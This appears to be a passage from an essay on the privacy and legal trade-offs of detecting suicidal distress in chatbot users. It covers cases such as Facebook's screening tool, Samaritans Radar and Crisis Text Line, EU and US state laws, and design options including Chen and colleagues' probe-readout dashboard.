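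Becker's Hospital Review's *Here’s why Facebook’s suicide-screening tool is used in the US* quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, as writing in November 2018 that the company had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in a year. We can't tell from this count how many of them were in danger or whether they were better off afterwards.

Some of the contacts were coercive. Advisory Board (2019), a healthcare research firm, summarised *New York Times* reporting that an alert could lead to a hospital screening against the user's will. *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance* describes a 2018 case in which a Facebook employee in Texas reportedly alerted police in India about a 21-year-old who had posted a suicide note. Police in Mumbai, who have the power to authorise involuntary psychiatric treatment, went to his home. He had stated his intention, whereas an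 alert based on a model's internal representations would let police use the same powers on weaker evidence.

The Regulatory Review criticized Facebook for revealing little about its predictions. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell how often the system was wrong, even though it scored nearly everything people posted.

### Samaritans Radar

Samaritans Radar monitored people's tweets and sent alerts to subscribers. According to Samaritans, the charity launched it on 29 October 2014 and suspended it on 7 November after objections, including serious concerns from people in the mental health community on Twitter. Nobody had told the people it monitored or asked for their consent. Critics feared that users would censor their tweets and that Twitter would become less safe for people looking for support. They also pointed out that a bully could subscribe to a victim's alerts as easily as a friend could.

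The regulator also wrote that Samaritans had tested the software mostly on people connected to the project, many of whom were keen for it to succeed. Media reports suggested that only 4% of alerts were genuine, and the regulator questioned whether processing with such a low success rate could be fair. It concluded that the plug-in had risked causing distress and had probably broken the law, although it knew of no complaint showing that anyone had been harmed in those nine days.

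Although the software was meant to nudge friends, it also kept every tweet it flagged and a count of flags for each account. The charity later deleted these records.

A probe could well be more accurate than Radar, which only searched for keywords, but that would address only the complaint about false alarms. People would still have been monitored without their knowledge, and the alerts would still have gone to recipients they hadn't chosen.

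### Crisis Text Line

Data from people in distress can end up serving another purpose. Crisis Text Line, a US helpline that people contact by text message, shared conversation data with Loris.ai, which sells software to help customer-service staff judge how a customer feels. The BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship* reports that Loris had described insights from nearly 200 million messages as the core of its AI. The helpline ended the arrangement in January 2022, after the news site Politico drew attention to it, and asked Loris to delete the data.

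Crisis Text Line said in its defence that it had removed all identifying details and that everyone who texted had consented. It sent its terms in an automatic reply to each person's first message. One privacy researcher doubted that people in a crisis could give meaningful consent this way. A board member said publicly that she had been wrong to agree to the arrangement.

The helpline also quoted praise for its data practices from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group. EPIC replied in *The Verge* (2022) that the quotation was out of context. Its comments had concerned data sharing for academic research and were based on a discussion with the helpline, not a technical review.

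Removing names may have protected individuals here, but messages that people sent in distress were still used to help build a sales product. A company with years of distress scores would be similarly tempted to reuse them, since they would be excellent training data for software that detects customers' moods.

### European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places information about mental health in a special category of personal data, which companies may process only on specific grounds, such as the person's explicit consent. The category includes data that reveal something about a person's health, even if the inference is uncertain. In the 2024 Lindenapotheke case, the EU's Court of Justice held that orders for pharmacy medicines count as health data even though the customer may be buying for someone else. A suicide-risk score linked to an account would therefore very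 probably count. It is less clear whether a score for ordinary sadness would.

The GDPR covers nearly anything a company does with personal data, however briefly, so it still applies if the company erases a score at once. But erasing the score at once makes it much easier to comply with the rules that a company should collect no more data than it needs and keep it no longer than necessary.

The regulation also allows the use of health data to protect someone's life, but only when the person is physically or legally unable to consent. A user typing to a chatbot can usually be asked for consent, so getting it in advance is the most obvious route, though someone in crisis may be unable to give it freely.

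Facebook did not offer its suicide detection in the EU. Becker's Hospital Review attributes this to the GDPR's consent rules, but Facebook would not confirm the exact reason to VICE News. Law lecturer Paul Bernal told WIRED that flagging someone as a suicide risk creates new sensitive data (*Facebook's suicide alert tool isn't coming to the EU. Here's why*). The UK regulator had reasoned similarly about Samaritans Radar under an older law.

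The EU's AI Act has rules on emotion recognition, but they mostly don't cover typed conversations. The Act, as adopted in 2024, defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines confirm that this definition covers analysing how someone types but not the content of what they write. A probe that infers distress from a typed message such as "I can't go on" is therefore not an emotion recognition system under the Act. In workplaces and schools, the Act bans software that infers distress from a trembling voice, except for medical or safety reasons.

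This distinction between voice and text is hard to defend from the user's point of view, because a typed confession can reveal more than a tone of voice. Another rule in the Act, which does apply to text, bans AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities in ways that distort their behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. But it covers only vulnerability due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, and it isn't clear that it protects someone who is grieving.

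### Duties to detect in California and New York

Some US states require chatbot companies to look for users at risk. California's and New York's laws cover "companion" chatbots. Eichen and Leong (*Adam's Law*, 2026) expect California's definition to include some general-purpose chatbots too, because it depends on what a system can do rather than how the company markets it.

| Law | Users it protects | What the company must do | Limits on data |
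|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 (since November 2025) | Everyone | Make reasonable efforts to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and refer the user to crisis services | None in the detection rule |
| California, SB 243 (since January 2026) | Everyone | Have a protocol that includes a crisis referral when a user expresses suicidal thoughts | Annual reports may not identify users |
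| California, Adam's Law (mostly from July 2027) | Under-18s | When a threat is credible and imminent, notify a linked parent or connect the child to a helpline | No memory between chats by default, no sale of data, limits on advertising |
| New York, Article 48 (from January 2027) | Under-18s, and anyone whose age the company hasn't checked | Avoid a list of "unsafe" features | No use of older information about health or well-being |

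The two laws already in force depend on what users express. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires companies to detect a user's "expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm", and the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) has similar wording. A text classifier can detect such expressions, so neither law requires a company to read activations. The dog message contains no such expression and would probably not trigger either duty.

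Penalties give companies a reason to detect too much. Mitrani reports in *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* that New York's penalties run up to $15,000 a day. Californians who are injured because a company broke SB 243 can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. These provisions include no comparable penalty for showing the helpline number too often.

From July 2027, SB 243 also requires companies to report how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. A company can comply by keeping a count, without recording who saw each referral. However, the count won't show how many referrals were mistaken or how many users the system missed. The law requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation but doesn't define them.

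Governor Gavin Newsom signed Adam's Law in September 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, and the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children* also lists parental notice as a requirement. The text of the law, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), is less strict. A company must take at least one of two steps, and connecting the child directly to 988 (the US crisis line) or a similar service is enough.

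If the company alerts a parent, it must tell the child. It may not alert the parent if doing so could put the child at risk of serious harm, though the law doesn't specify how the company would know that. The company must also tell children with linked accounts in advance that a parent may get an alert. Telling them is fairer than monitoring them secretly, but it will probably lead some of them to say less.

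### Where the duties conflict

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that companies may need to monitor conversations and keep sensitive mental health information to identify suicidal users, and that doing so could conflict with their privacy obligations. The newer laws make this conflict worse.

Adam's Law requires a company that has alerted a parent to keep, for at least three years, any record of a conversation that indicates serious self-harm or a risk of it. The same applies if the company knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations. The company may not delete the child's account during that time. Families may need these records as evidence, but the rule also means that a company stores a teenager's sensitive conversations for years, even if the alarm was false.

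On the most natural reading, a company that connects the child to a helpline instead doesn't have to keep the conversation unless serious self-harm follows. The helpline therefore involves fewer people and leaves fewer records, so it is the better choice for privacy whenever it protects the child equally well.

By contrast, New York's Article 48 forbids chatbots for minors from using information about a user's health or well-being that is more than twelve hours old or comes from an earlier session (New York State Senate, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul said that chatbots would no longer be allowed to keep such information (quoted in LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*), but the clause restricts its use, not its storage.

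The clause would make it hard to sell things to a teenager with insomnia based on what they told a chatbot last week. It would also seem to stop the chatbot from connecting last week's sleeplessness with today's message about a dog. OpenAI's safety notes, which carry warning signs from one chat to another, look like the kind of feature the clause prohibits for minors. California's limit on memory avoids this problem by exempting information needed for a child's safety.

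Another clause in Article 48 bars unprompted questions about the user's emotions that go beyond a direct response to what the user asked. If the writer of the dog message is 16 and lives in New York, it may soon be unlawful for the chatbot to ask how they feel about parting with the dog. Article 48 leaves in place the older duty to detect suicidal users, but that duty begins only when the user has expressed something. A policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum told LaCasse that it's unclear where ordinary conversation ends and prohibited behaviour begins, so regulators or courts may well read these clauses more narrowly.

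To protect minors, Adam's Law also requires companies to either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Eichen and Leong explain that apps will mostly receive an age bracket from the phone's operating system or app store. For chatbots on the web, draft rules would allow companies to check age through facial analysis or government identification, so adults may have to provide a photograph before using one, even for help with a letter.

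### Designs that give up less

A company can change how long it keeps a score, who sees it and where the software computes it. The table compares some designs by what they still protect against.

| Design | What still works | What no longer works | Privacy cost that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the score after each message | A helpline number after an alarming message | Detecting a slow decline | Very low |
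| Keep one running score until the conversation ends | Detecting a decline within a conversation | Detecting a decline across conversations | Low |
| Let no person see the scores | All actions on the screen | Human review and alerts | Low, if the company keeps its promise |
| Ask users to opt in | Everything, for those who agree | Everything, for those who don't | Whatever the user accepted |
| Run the detector on the user's device | All actions on the screen | Central review | Very low, though the company still gets the text |
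| Show users the reading | Everything, with a chance to correct it | Possibly some protection, if users switch it off | Others may see the screen |

The second design is a good compromise. A running average can detect when a user's state slowly gets worse, and the software has to store only one number per conversation, which it can update after every message and delete at the end.

Running the detector on the user's own device suits text classifiers much better than probes. A small text classifier could run on a phone and offer a helpline number without the company knowing. A probe needs the model's activations, which for a large chatbot are in the company's data centre unless the whole model runs on the user's device.

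Requiring users to opt in respects their choice but limits how many people a trigger can reach. If 20% of users agreed and the detector caught 95% of their cases, it would catch only 19% of all cases, assuming that those who agree are at average risk. People who intend to hide their plans presumably won't agree. When the trigger only shows a helpline number, missing so many cases seems worse than keeping a score for a few minutes. Opting in makes much more sense for alerts to a friend or relative, because users can choose a trusted contact while they are well.

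If a company erases everything, nobody can check how often the detector was wrong or whether it failed one group more than another. The evaluation with consenting users would help here too, because the company could keep detailed records for those volunteers and none for everyone else. However, volunteers may differ from the people who most need help.

A reasonable arrangement would therefore keep one running score per conversation, let only software act on it, and contact other people only if the user has agreed beforehand. It would still need a published rule against using the scores for advertising. Adam's Law forbids companies from using personal information in children's chats to target advertisements at them, but it doesn't extend this protection to users the company knows are adults.

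### Showing users the reading

Chen and colleagues also built a dashboard next to the chat that displayed their probes' readings of a user's age, gender, education and social class. Each attribute started as "unknown", and the dashboard then showed the most likely category with a confidence percentage. Users could correct a reading by pinning an attribute, for example to "male". The system then steered the model toward the pinned value and generated a new answer.

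Chen and colleagues tested the dashboard with 19 people, who asked for advice on an outfit for a birthday party, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan. Each person used an ordinary chat window for one task, the display without controls for another and the full dashboard for the third.

After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Averaged over all turns, they were right 70.4% of the time for men but only 58.6% for women. Some women were frustrated by this, and one said she felt a little offended at not being understood. Even wrong readings often matched the model's behaviour. One man who hadn't mentioned his gender kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed the model represented him as female.

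Participants also used the controls to find biases. When one set social class to "low", the system shortened a ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days. Three said they got more detailed answers after telling the system they were men. One woman who got better answers this way said it made her sad that the best settings didn't match her own profile.

Five participants found it uncomfortable to see what the chatbot had inferred, and seven worried about privacy, some of them because a company might use the readings for advertising. But on average, participants strongly wanted to see the user model (6.1 out of 7) and use the controls (6.0 out of 7). One said that if the model was always there, she would rather see and adjust it than have it hidden.

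That comment is a good reason to think that not every readout is surveillance. Users learned from the readout about something in the system that had already been influencing the answers they received. If the same probe's output had gone to a company's private log, only the company would have known.

The study was small, and 16 of the participants were students or researchers, so it gives little idea of how the general public would react. The participants were planning outfits and holidays, and the dashboard didn't display moods. Someone in despair might be alarmed to see "suicide risk: 80%", or humiliated if another person could see the screen. Six participants already thought that readings of gender or class could be uncomfortable to see, especially when wrong.

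In Chen and colleagues' system, correcting the model's reading of a user changes how the model treats them. If mood had a similar control, someone who set it to "calm" could remove the model's caution when they needed it. A safer design would let users correct or delete the reading but keep the helpline number available.

For the dog message, the chatbot could show a small notice saying that it has taken the message as a possible sign of distress, and offer "I'm just moving house" as a reply. The user could then decide whether to provide this missing information. A user who wanted to hide a plan could click the same reply, so the company shouldn't treat the click as proof that the user is fine.
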